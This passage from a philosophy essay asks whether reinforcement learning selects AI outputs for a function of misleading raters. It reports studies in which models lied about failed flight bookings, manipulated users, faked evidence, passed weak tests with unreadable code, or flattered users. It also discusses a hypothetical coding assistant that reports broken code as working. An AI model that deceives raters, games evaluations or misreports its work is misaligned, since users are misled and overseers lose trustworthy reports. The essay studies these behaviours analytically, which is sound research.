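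Barzdukas and colleagues also observed such a contest in a small but real language model. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions marked "A" correctly and refused those marked "B", and Bob did the reverse. They then used RL on questions marked "A" and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice nearly every time. When they used questions marked "B" instead, Bob became dominant. The name at the start of the answer became more common along with the successful style, although the name itself was not rewarded, like the green colour of the small balls in Sober's toy.

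This model contains two distinct styles by design, whereas an ordinary chatbot's styles shade into one another. All of a chatbot's answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer makes similar answers more likely. The shares of different kinds of answer in a real model therefore won't follow the replicator equation closely, although better-scoring kinds still tend to become more common as others become rarer.

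Training seems to meet Garson's requirement of competition. A falling share of cautious reports doesn't prove competition by itself, since the share of soft rocks on a beach also falls as they erode. But soft rocks would erode just as fast without the hard rocks, whereas cautious reports wouldn't decline if there were no confident reports to outscore them. The model also gives only one answer at a time, so one style of answer excludes another, much as a muscle fibre has room for only one synapse. These styles are dispositions of a single network, but a rat that learns to press a lever also has only one brain, and Garson accepts that its learning creates functions.

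Reinforcement learning also passes Skinner's test, since the model gives an answer, the answer earns a score, and the score changes how often the model gives similar answers. Whether it meets Millikan's condition is less clear. If the high-scoring reports had been more cautious, later reports would have been too, which is roughly how a copy depends on its original. However, a later report is usually shaped by thousands of earlier ones, each with a tiny influence. Still, if the rat's second press counts as a copy of the first, it is hard to see why a later report shouldn't count as a copy of the earlier ones.

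### When the right answer comes from outside

Pre-training makes the next piece of an existing text more probable, even if the model would almost never have produced it. It doesn't score answers that the model has tried out. Pre-training therefore fails Skinner's test when we apply it to the model's output, because the text that becomes more common is something another writer wrote.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, offer the best reason to think that this kind of training might still be selection. They compared gradient descent with a method that plainly works by trial and error. A program adds a small random number to every weight in a network, measures the error again, and keeps the change if the error fell or reverses it if the error rose. They proved that as the random changes get smaller, the weights follow the path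 of gradient descent with added random noise, which cancels out when averaged over many runs.

They then checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine curve. One network had eight hidden layers and 7,489 adjustable numbers. The average of 100 runs of random mutation was essentially the network that gradient descent produced. The method uses only one copy of the network at a time, and they say it doesn't need a population.

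The match between evolution by mutation and gradient descent is exact only for vanishingly small mutations. With larger mutations, the network can still learn, but it follows a different path. Evolutionary methods in which networks interact don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

Even where the match holds, the two methods differ in why a weight has its value. Random mutation produces a changed copy of the network, and whichever of the two makes larger errors is discarded. Gradient descent adjusts the weights without discarding a rival network. Suppose a breeder keeps the cows that give the most milk for fifty generations, while a genetic engineer calculates what the resulting genome would be and builds it. The two herds could be identical, but only the breeder's cows would have their genes because earlier cows with those genes gave more milk.

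### What a shared equation can show

Frank goes further than Whitelam and colleagues. He argues that natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms all follow one law,

Δθ = **M f** + **b** + **ξ**,

where θ stands for the traits or the weights. The force **f** is the slope of performance, **M** rescales the step in each direction, **b** covers effects such as momentum, and **ξ** is noise. He derives this from the Price equation, first for the average of a population. He then lets the members of the population become more and more alike until only one set of weights is left.

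In natural selection, **M** describes how much the members of a population vary. If no animal in a herd has a gene for longer legs, selection can't lengthen the herd's legs, even if longer legs would be useful. In simple gradient descent, **M** is a step size that the developer chooses, and the weights can move in a direction in which there was no variation. The same equation holds for both processes, but simple gradient descent lacks the variants that Garson's theory depends on.

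Frank himself says that the forms of the Price equation are "simply notational descriptions for change". They also apply to the rocks on the beach, which have no functions. Suppose that half the rocks have hardness 7 and half have hardness 3, and that half the soft ones wear away. Hard rocks now make up two thirds of the total, so their "relative fitness" is 4/3 and the soft rocks' is 2/3. The covariance of fitness with hardness is 0.67, which equals the rise in average hardness from 5 to 5.67, as the equation requires.

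Under the equation, whether gradient descent counts as selection also depends on what we take the population to be. If the population is the one network, the covariance is zero, because a single thing can't vary, and the whole change falls under the second term, which covers change within individuals. If the population is the set of possible outputs, the change can fall under the first term, as it did for RL.

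Pre-training can take that form as well. Let *p*(*y*) be how often a piece of text *y* comes next in the training material and π(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. Define the fitness of *y* as *p*(*y*)/π(*y*), which averages exactly 1, as relative fitness should. The expected change in the weights is then

η Cov(*p*/π, ∇log π).

This has the same form as the result for RL, but here an output's "fitness" depends only on how often people wrote it and how rarely the model predicts it, not on anything the model's outputs did. The match therefore can't show that an output has a function. We would need to know what caused the differences in fitness, and in RL part of the cause is what happened when the model gave each answer.

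Some philosophers would apply the same doubt to evolution. According to *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023), natural selection is only a statistical summary of what happens to individual organisms and causes nothing. On that view, selection can't be the source of functions even in animals. Purposes come from the activity of individual organisms, so it would hardly matter to teleosemantics whether gradient descent counts as selection.

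### Parts of the network and chosen examples

Pre-training might still give functions to parts of a network, such as Othello-GPT's record of the board. If activity along a pathway helps make the right prediction more probable, training tends to strengthen that pathway. This meets Shea's condition for a function, although accurate prediction is the only outcome that the feedback has stabilised.

The answer is less definite on Garson's theory. Pathways do affect one another, because once one predicts the next word well, little error remains and training hardly changes the others. But training can also strengthen several useful pathways at once, which looks more like Hebb's rule. Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights tend to stay large only if they keep reducing the error. This is a kind of differential retention, but the shrinking acts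 on each weight separately, as waves act on each rock on a beach. The pathways are perhaps more of a population than the rocks are, but less of one than the synapses on a muscle fibre.

In fine-tuning on chosen replies, a person does the selecting and gradient descent does the copying. Suppose a model writes eight replies to each request and a person picks the best one for the training set. The replies compete for one place, and a reply can win because of what it led the person to believe. Gradient descent then makes the model's later replies resemble the winners. Together, these steps come close to what Millikan requires.

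If the person keeps every reply that reaches a certain standard, the replies don't compete. Each passes or fails by itself, like the balls in Sober's toy, so Garson would have to say that they aren't a population. This is odd, since a reply that passes because it misled the person seems just as deceptive whether or not it had to beat another reply. It may be a reason to prefer Shea's condition in such cases.

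### Verdicts by theory and stage

| Condition | Pre-training | Fine-tuning on chosen replies | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Millikan:** copies of earlier items | Met for words and phrases that the model copies from people, which bring their public functions with them | Met, since later replies copy the chosen ones | Probably met, if later answers count as copies of high-scoring ones |
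| **Garson:** differential reproduction or retention in a population | Not met for outputs; arguable for pathways inside the network | Met if replies compete for places; not met if each passes or fails alone | Met for styles of answer |
| **Shea:** learning from feedback | Met, but only for predicting text | Met for matching the chosen replies; their effects on the person count through the choice | Met for earning the score and for the effects that earned it |

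The objection that gradient descent has only one network is therefore strongest against the claim that pre-training gives outputs functions. It is weak against the same claim about RL, where different answers compete with each other. RL is also where false reports of success are most likely to have spread because of their effects.

Someone who rejects the verdicts on copying could still appeal to Millikan's derived functions. A network's answers might derive their functions from the training program, which people made for a purpose. But it is hard to derive a function of misleading this way. If the program's purpose is to produce the behaviour the developer wants, the function of a false report is presumably to inform. If the program's purpose is instead to raise whatever score the developer supplies, the report's function is to score well, and misleading the rater is at most a means to that.

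## Selected to mislead, or selected to please?

Even if reinforcement learning is selection, a high-scoring answer usually has several effects, and it isn't obvious which of them training selected for. The rater finds the answer clear, believes it and gives it a high score. If it is wrong, she also ends up with a false belief. Wrong answers that score well have a function to mislead only if the false beliefs they caused help to explain why such answers became more common.

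### Links in a chain

Fodor's objection about the frog applies to rated answers too. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* traces the objection to Fodor's 1990 work and says it played a leading role in the idea that naturalistic theories of content may be doomed. Suppose that during training every confident report convinced its rater, and every report that convinced its rater got a high score. Fodor would ask what makes it true that training favoured convincing the rater rather than sounding confident or scoring highly.

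Sober's distinction separates the properties that were selected for from those that merely accompanied them. If the confident reports also tended to begin with "Certainly", and deleting the word leaves their scores unchanged, then they were not selected for beginning that way. But the distinction doesn't settle which step in a single causal chain was selected for, and here the confident wording produces the belief, which produces the score.

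Neander accepted that selection favours every link in the causal chain, as with her antelopes, but gave priority to the effect that the part itself is responsible for. If drought kills the high pasture and an antelope starves, nothing is wrong with its haemoglobin. Likewise, on this approach a report's function is to convince the rater, and it has not malfunctioned if it convinces her but a software fault then loses her score.

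Under Garson's stricter rule, only the first effect in the sequence is a function, and the later ones are benefits. The heart's function is to beat, and blood circulation is a benefit. Krstić relies on this rule when he separates the function of a deceptive behaviour from its result. For a rated report, the first effect is on the rater's mind, and the score is the benefit.

The result of applying the rule depends on how finely one divides the process. A rater might first notice fluent prose, then infer that the writer is competent, and only then accept the claim. The function would then be to seem competent, which needn't involve any falsehood. If a program gives the score, the first effect is a number, and no belief is involved.

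Other philosophers, including Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths, think the indeterminacy is real but harmless. Every link in the causal chain is a function, and which one we mention depends on our interests. A heart specialist may care about pumping and a lung specialist about the oxygen the blood delivers. On this view, a report can have the functions of convincing raters and scoring highly, and someone who claims it has a function to mislead needs only to show that misleading was one of the links.

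Dretske's reply to the problem of the bacteria helps to decide whether training selected for the wording or for the raters' belief. He suggested that a state represents a distant thing, rather than the nearby signs of it, if the animal can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing, because no fixed list of signs then explains the state. Barry Loewer objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that learning stops when the animal dies, which leaves a finite list. The objection also applies to models, because training stops too. Still, if a model learns many unrelated ways of writing whose only common feature is that raters believe the result, the belief explains the collection better than any feature of the wording does.

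### Telling the raters the truth

In the earlier example, the coding assistant's confident reports earn 0.8 on average and its cautious ones earn 0.4. Suppose that the program is broken every time and that the assistant always reports, confidently or cautiously, that it works. Raters have a few minutes for each report and give it 1 point if they think it is correct and 0 if they don't. They miss the error in 80 per cent of the confident reports and 40 per cent of the cautious ones, which produces the two averages.

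If we give the same reports to a second group of raters and tell them beforehand that the program is broken, they reject every report. Both styles earn 0, so neither has an advantage over the other. The only difference is that these raters can't be misled, so the confident style must have owed its advantage to misleading the first group. We can call this the informed-rater test.

Suppose also that raters add a tenth of a point to reports with a neat layout. Informed raters add it too, because a tidy report is easier to read whether or not its claim is true. Training favours the layout because raters like it.

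| | Raters don't know the truth | Raters know the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of confident over cautious reports | 0.4 | 0 |
| Advantage of neat over untidy reports | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Real results would probably be mixed. If informed raters still scored confident reports 0.1 higher than cautious ones, then 0.3 of the original 0.4 gap came from misleading raters and 0.1 from raters' taste for confidence.

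The example is also too simple in assuming that every report is wrong. Suppose that three quarters of the reports are right. Raters accept 95 per cent of the right reports in the confident style and 85 per cent in the cautious style, and they accept wrong reports at the same rates as before. The advantage of confidence is then

0.75 × (0.95 − 0.85) + 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.075 + 0.10 = 0.175.

Confidence now raises the scores of true reports as well as false ones, so one could say that its function is to convince, and that it misleads only when the report is wrong. Whether it also has a function to mislead depends on whether the model writes true and false reports differently. Just as capuchins have a separate habit of calling when a dominant monkey is near the food, a model might come to write more confidently when its code has failed. Training favors this habit, because confidence adds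 0.40 to the score of a wrong report and only 0.10 to that of a right one. The habit would have a function to mislead even if confidence in general did not.

The test can also give a misleading result when raters were already wrong. The answer that repeats the Great Wall myth would lose its advantage once raters knew the truth, just as the confident reports do, even though it scored well by agreeing with raters, not by misleading them. To separate the two cases, one would have to ask raters what they believe before and after they read the answer. If the answer makes them surer of the myth, it has misled them to that extent.

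### What training would have done otherwise

The informed-rater test compares scores, but one can also ask whether the finished model would have become as confident if misleading raters had not been rewarded. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) formally treat questions like this in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change its shape if the pipe were wider.

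Their main example is a mouse standing on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse will switch. It will also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

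Kenton and colleagues then separate what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, because the ice mattered only through its position and its position mattered only through the cheese. In a training run that depends on human raters, the style of answer corresponds to the mouse's choice, the rater's belief to its position and the score to the cheese. If scores stopped depending on what raters believe, training would stop adapting to whatever convinces them. So training selects for the rater's belief only as a means to the score. Training can still select for misleading answers, because selection favours the means to an outcome as well as the outcome itself.

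In this comparison, the training process corresponds to the mouse. Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the model it produces, because the weights no longer change after training. Similarly, they note that if someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would behave as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. Applying the test to a chatbot therefore requires changing how scores depend on beliefs and retraining the model, not just showing the finished model a well-informed user.

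Retraining can also show whether the confident style would be common even if it didn't mislead raters, which the scores don't show. If the style was already common after pre-training, it may stay common when informed raters score both styles equally, because equal scores leave each style's share of the outputs roughly unchanged. The fact that the style misled raters would then explain why it became more common, but not why the model used it in the first place.

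The formal method's guarantee assumes that agents always find the best policy. Real training often fails to find it, so a model's failure to adapt may only mean that training searched badly. The method also tests how a training process would respond, which can differ from what it has done. A process might be such that it would reward misleading answers that got past its raters, even though the raters happened to catch every error. Kenton and colleagues' test would still show that the process responds to what raters believe, but no output would have a function to mislead, because no earlier output would have spread by misleading anyone.

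### Errors the evaluator could not see

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used RLHF to train simulated robots, showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only seemed to be grasping the object in the video.

The researchers dealt with this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth. That comes close to informing the raters, since it changed little besides what they could tell about the hand. It is also hard to think of another reason to prefer a hand that hovers in front of an object, and the people fooled by the illusion were the ones whose choices shaped the score. The case is therefore good evidence of selection for misleading, but it is a single anecdote, without figures for how many raters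 were fooled or how often the trick recurred.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced something similar in a language model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot mentioned the error. Over training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.

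The lie about the booking earns approval because the user doesn't know the truth. If users could see the error message, the lie would presumably gain nothing, although Williams and colleagues did not run that version. In a test with no counterpart in Christiano's experiment, they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users more subtly, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Both behaviours avoid reporting the failure, so approval explains both, and misleading the user was the means that worked best until the filter removed it.

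This is selection for misleading if a simulated user can be misled. Whether a language model playing a customer has beliefs is as unsettled as whether the chatbot has intentions, but the simulated customer's ratings did depend on what the chatbot said about the booking. A larger doubt is whether real customers would rate the chatbot the same way, because these ratings came within a turn or two of conversation, and someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket will give a very different one. Williams and colleagues argue that real users also reward what pleases them in the short term, but they tested no real users.

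### More convincing after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did test people, to find out whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at persuading them that it is right without making it right more often. In one task the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Each model had about 7 billion weights.

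After training, 35 people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Their approval rose after RLHF in every version of the experiment, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. The table shows the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

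| Task and source of the training score | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by a model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, scored by a model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

In the first of these versions, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change, because those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the later ones and wrote slightly more tests for them.

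The trained models misled people in several ways. They invented more plausible evidence, picked passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and argued more consistently for it. They also wrote incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of and were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 per cent, but evaluators caught the error only in the untrained model's program.

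So training made these models more misleading, but it doesn't follow that training selected for misleading, because none of these evaluators took part in it. Software computed the scores. In the coding task, Wen and colleagues had found in a pilot study that people checked code with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so they gave a full score to any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. A program could score well whether or not anyone could read it or believed it was correct. Unreadable code helped to mislead the evaluators, but training can't have favoured it for that reason. In Sober's terms, there was selection of unreadable programs, perhaps because they were good at passing the simple tests, but no selection for being unreadable.

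The question-answering task is harder to classify, because the scoring models had learned from people's judgements. Suppose engineers build a machine that approaches whatever flashes real male fireflies approach, and breeders keep the *Photuris* females that attract it. After some generations the flashes might fool real males very well, although none had ever fooled one. On a strict selected-effects account, the flashes' function is to attract the machine. One could reply that the machine responds as it does only because real males do, so the weakness of real males still explains why the flashes spread. This reply has some force, but for the question-answering task it also requires that the people whose judgements trained the scoring models were wrong. If the arguments that persuaded them were mostly good, the scoring model might have learned what good arguments look like, and the trained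 model might then have found imitations of good arguments that no person had ever accepted.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with scores that depended only on the truth. An answer to a question scored only if it was correct, and a program scored only if it passed every test. They had people judge outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose much less than after ordinary training. Repeating the training with a different score is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues' method calls for, and the result shows that the gap between the original score and the truth caused most of the increase seen after ordinary training.

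It still doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' false beliefs. In the question-answering task, the new score ignored the arguments, so it removed any reward for pleasing prose as well as for misleading prose. The resulting arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. An informed-rater version would still have people judge the arguments but would tell them which answer was correct.

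### Approval without a false belief

In some of the settings that Williams and colleagues tried, users did not need to believe anything false to approve of an answer. In one, a user tempted by drugs, theft or violence talks to a therapy chatbot and gives a thumbs-up if the chatbot supports the temptation. The chatbot learned to support it, and in some cases to offer advice on how to go ahead. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to identify those users from what the prompt said about them, support their temptations and give everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

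These behaviours may be worse than the lie about the flight, but they probably have a different function. The simulated users approved because they wanted support, so telling them about the dangers of drugs would probably not have changed their ratings, as with the neat layout. In a third, intermediate setting, users who were unsure whether to try something harmful tended to rate the conversation well if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead, presumably by giving them an inaccurate picture of the risk. Misleading users could therefore be part of how the omission led to good ratings, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

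Williams and colleagues also looked at the therapy model's written reasoning when they asked it to think before answering. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while explicitly planning to manipulate the user. But the ratings alone had determined which advice training reinforced, and the model had not written out any reasoning during training. So even if the stated reasons were sincere in some sense, they don't show what the advice was selected for. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. All these systems, like those of Wen and colleagues, were small even by 2024 standards, and the percentages don't show how often current systems mislead people.

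A commercial system showed the tendency to please a year later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The model had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

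This episode involved real people, and the users who gave the ratings were the same sort of people the update later flattered. But it is evidence of selection to please rather than to mislead. OpenAI published no measurements of what users came to believe, and its explanation of the causes was a judgement about several changes made together. Someone who hears that her business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs-up because she now believes it, or because praise is pleasant even when she discounts it. The informed-rater test could separate these possibilities by showing users an independent assessment of their plan first and checking whether praise still earned as many thumbs-up.

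### Guessing for marks

Training can also reward a habit that produces falsehoods, even when it rewards none of the falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading chatbot for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their explanation has two parts, neither of which requires anyone to be fooled.

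The first part concerns pre-training. No pattern lets a model work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model that matches the statistics of its training text will produce plausible dates for people whose birthdays it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. Roughly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pre-trained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The false dates come from a gap in the data, and their effect on readers played no part in producing them.

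The second part explains why later training doesn't remove them. Most tests developers use to compare models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so even a tiny chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit at all for "I don't know". They argue that optimising models for such tests reinforces guessing.

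On this account, the grader has the right answer, so it is in effect an informed rater, and it gives a wrong birthday 0 points. Guessing becomes more common because right guesses earn points and wrong ones lose none. If the guesses have a function, it is to be correct, and a false birthday fails to perform that function. A user who believes the date has a false belief, but no earlier user's or rater's false belief helped to produce the guess.

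This also complicates the usual contrast between hallucination and deception. *AI Deception* attributes hallucinations to deficits in capability and says that deception often emerges as capabilities advance. But even a model that could tell it was unsure would do better on these tests by guessing, so an incentive can produce a false answer that isn't deceptive in the functional sense.

Explanations other than Kalai and colleagues' may apply to the same answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents theirs alongside an account on which RLHF also produces falsehoods, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the models that predict raters' choices inherit a preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade the answers in some of the ten tests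 and may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. Such a bluff scores because it looks right, so the argument from the informed grader does not apply to it.

The two explanations predict different remedies. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, because a wrong answer will lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for guessing is then

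*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and a model that is 80 per cent sure does better to say that it doesn't know. This should discourage guesses whose only attraction is that errors are free. It would do much less about the coding assistant's confident reports, since a rater can't deduct points for an error she hasn't noticed. If confident falsehoods survive a penalty for errors but disappear when raters know the truth, that is evidence that training favoured them for misleading people.

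## Systems with no history, copied weights, and theories that leave history out

The evidence that an output has a function to mislead comes from a system's past, such as which raters believed which reports. Suppose a network had exactly the same weights as the coding assistant but had never been trained. It would give the same false reports, and developers would believe them just as often. Yet on a selected-effects theory those reports would have no function. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about a similar case involving a man with no past.

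### The man from the swamp

In a 1987 paper, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson insisted that there is one. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, and Davidson did not see how it could mean anything by its sounds or have any thoughts.

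Millikan had imagined a similar double in 1984 and also denied that it would have thoughts. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was concerned that Swampman had never learned anything, while she was concerned mainly that natural selection had not shaped his brain. A network's training is closer to the kind of history Davidson had in mind.

Many philosophers treat Swampman as an objection to historical theories. He would notice that he was standing in water and head for the dry bank, so it seems odd to deny that he represents the water. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) calls this the scariest threat to such theories and mentions two related complaints. One is that if a state's content depends on its history, we often can't know the content, because we don't know the history. The other is that if a state's history makes no difference to what it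 does now, content that depends on that history explains nothing about behaviour.

Both complaints apply to AI outputs. If a developer lost its rating records, people might never find out what its model's false reports were for. A report with a function to mislead also has the same effect on its reader as an identical report without one.

### Replies that keep history

Karen Neander and Millikan both accept that Swampman lacks functions. As Millikan reports, Neander points out that biologists define a species by descent, so Swampman isn't human, and that philosophers have no business changing the definition. Millikan agrees about species but thinks more is needed to show that the dispute isn't just about words.

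Millikan's own argument concerns what we can learn about one thing by examining another. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs inherit copies of their genes from earlier frogs and selection removes most harmful changes. Millikan calls a group a "real kind" if many such inferences succeed for a good reason, and she counts even 1969 Plymouth Valiants as a rough real kind. Davidson belongs to one real kind with you through shared descent, and to another with Swampman because they have the same internal structure. But the only real kind that includes both you and Swampman is the one that covers every physical object. You could predict that Swampman salivates, but only because he is like Davidson and Davidson is human.

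She concludes that nothing in Swampman's body works properly or improperly, except relative to somebody's interests. We judge an eye defective by the standard of the creature's own group, and Swampman has no group. By her reasoning, if cannibals could make good soup from his brain, making soup would be as much its function as thinking.

Swampman's present dispositions may not be enough to settle what his thoughts are about. His "wife" thoughts would tend to occur when Davidson's wife walked in, but also if he met a good enough lookalike, and we can imagine any number of lookalikes. To exclude them, we would have to say that he meets them only in abnormal conditions, and Millikan thinks that only history can determine which conditions are normal.

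Papineau argued in his 2001 paper *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* that Swampman is "not even the start of an objection". On his view, teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is, not of our everyday concept of it. People recognised water by its look and taste long before chemists found that it is H₂O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not refute that finding, because it would not be water. Likewise, Swampman may fit our everyday concept of someone who represents the world without representing anything.

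Peter Schulte objected that the comparison with water fails. Being H₂O explains why water boils and flows as it does, but a state's history doesn't explain what it does now. In *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* (2022), Papineau replies that the essence of a kind is meant to explain why certain properties keep occurring together. Swifts, insect-eating bats and dragonflies all have keen senses, large mouths and an ability to swoop because similar selective pressures produced these features, not because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Papineau argues that the same is true of representation. Many animal lineages have independently evolved states that stand in for things in the world, and these systems also share other features, such as recognising the same thing from different angles. He takes selection to be the essence of representation because it explains this pattern.

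Papineau concedes that if the world contained many swamp creatures, science could not have found that selection is what all representing systems share. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious isn't enough. AI makes Papineau's concession more important, because engineers can change a network's behaviour by writing new values into its weights. But so far, edited networks are poor examples of swamp creatures, since they owe nearly all their abilities to training.

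In his reply, as Landau and Keren explain it, Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it once he began to act and learn from the results. This helps less with a chatbot, because developers usually run a trained network with fixed weights, whereas Swampman would start learning within minutes. A never-trained duplicate of the coding assistant could therefore give false reports for years without any feedback changing it. On Shea's approach, its reports would probably have no function unless somebody trained it further or kept it running because of what the reports achieved.

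### Functions without a past

Other philosophers keep functions but define them without history. Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, does so because he thinks historical theories are circular. These theories explain what a particular heart is for by what earlier hearts did, so they need a way to determine which earlier organs were hearts. If hearts are identified as organs with the function of pumping blood, the explanation relies on the notion of function it was supposed to explain. The problem is less serious for AI outputs, because we can group reports by their wording or their effect on the score without first deciding what they are for.

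Nanay instead proposes, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, its success in passing on its genes, partly through relatives. A failing heart has the function of pumping because pumping would help the organism, and Swampman's heart has that function for the same reason. Only fairly realistic possibilities count. Wiggling your ears would help you survive if it killed every approaching predator, but that possibility is too far-fetched to make killing predators a function of your ears. Nanay says that which possibilities are close enough depends on what we are trying to explain.

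A language model has no genes to pass on, so under Nanay's definition its reports, true or false, have no function unless we replace fitness with something else. His theory of representation also covers only states that directly guide action, such as the one that controls how wide you open your hand to pick up a cup.

The goal-contribution account of Gualtiero Piccinini and his co-authors extends more easily to AI. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini say that a trait's functions are the regular contributions that traits of its type make to an organism's goals, which are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. If a new mutation lets a bacterium digest a new sugar, the mutation has a function immediately, before selection has acted on it. Lucky benefits are not functions. A headache might send someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office,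 but saving people from bombs isn't a function of headaches.

In *Rethinking Functions*, Dong and Piccinini (2024) say that the function of a new device or feature is its regular contribution to its users' goals, whether its inventor planned it, copied it or made it by accident. The coding assistant's users want to know whether their tests pass. Misleading them doesn't serve that goal, so on this account it is not the function of the false reports, even if such reports became common by misleading raters. If a fraudster used the same model on his victims, misleading them would serve his goals and so would be a function.

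Dong and Piccinini accept that there are several useful notions of function, and that one of them requires selection. They also admit that "regular" is vague, and suggest that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. In a comment under their post, Fabian Hundertmark replies that their account then can't avoid selection. He also asks whether at least one trait of a type must have the effect for it to be a function of that type. If not, a womb would have the function of releasing mature eggs, since doing so would help reproduction, although no womb can do it.

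In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski addresses accidental meaning by distinguishing "historically-optimized" things, which a process such as evolution or training has improved for a purpose, from "structurally-optimized" things, which are built as if for that purpose, whatever their origin. A thing is structurally optimised if assuming the purpose lets us predict its features well. We can predict a great deal about Swampman's thoughts by assuming that they are there to match the world, so they count as structurally optimised.

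The difficulty with relying only on structure is that accidental patterns also count as meaningful. Atoms of gas have probably formed the pattern "1+1=2" somewhere in the universe, and Demski says this pattern means something if only structure matters. If history is required, he says, Swampman's thoughts mean nothing, at least at first. He regards this as a choice between two notions of meaning, and adds that Swampman's brain would soon start improving its own thoughts, which would give them a history.

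### Which conditions count?

Hundertmark argues that theories that leave history out face a dilemma, because they rely on what a system would do, which depends on its circumstances. He mainly criticizes the theories of Nanay and Timothy Schroeder. Schroeder holds that things get functions from processes that regulate them, as the body regulates its temperature. On this view, a state in the visual system represents prey only if the system would correct the state when no prey was there.

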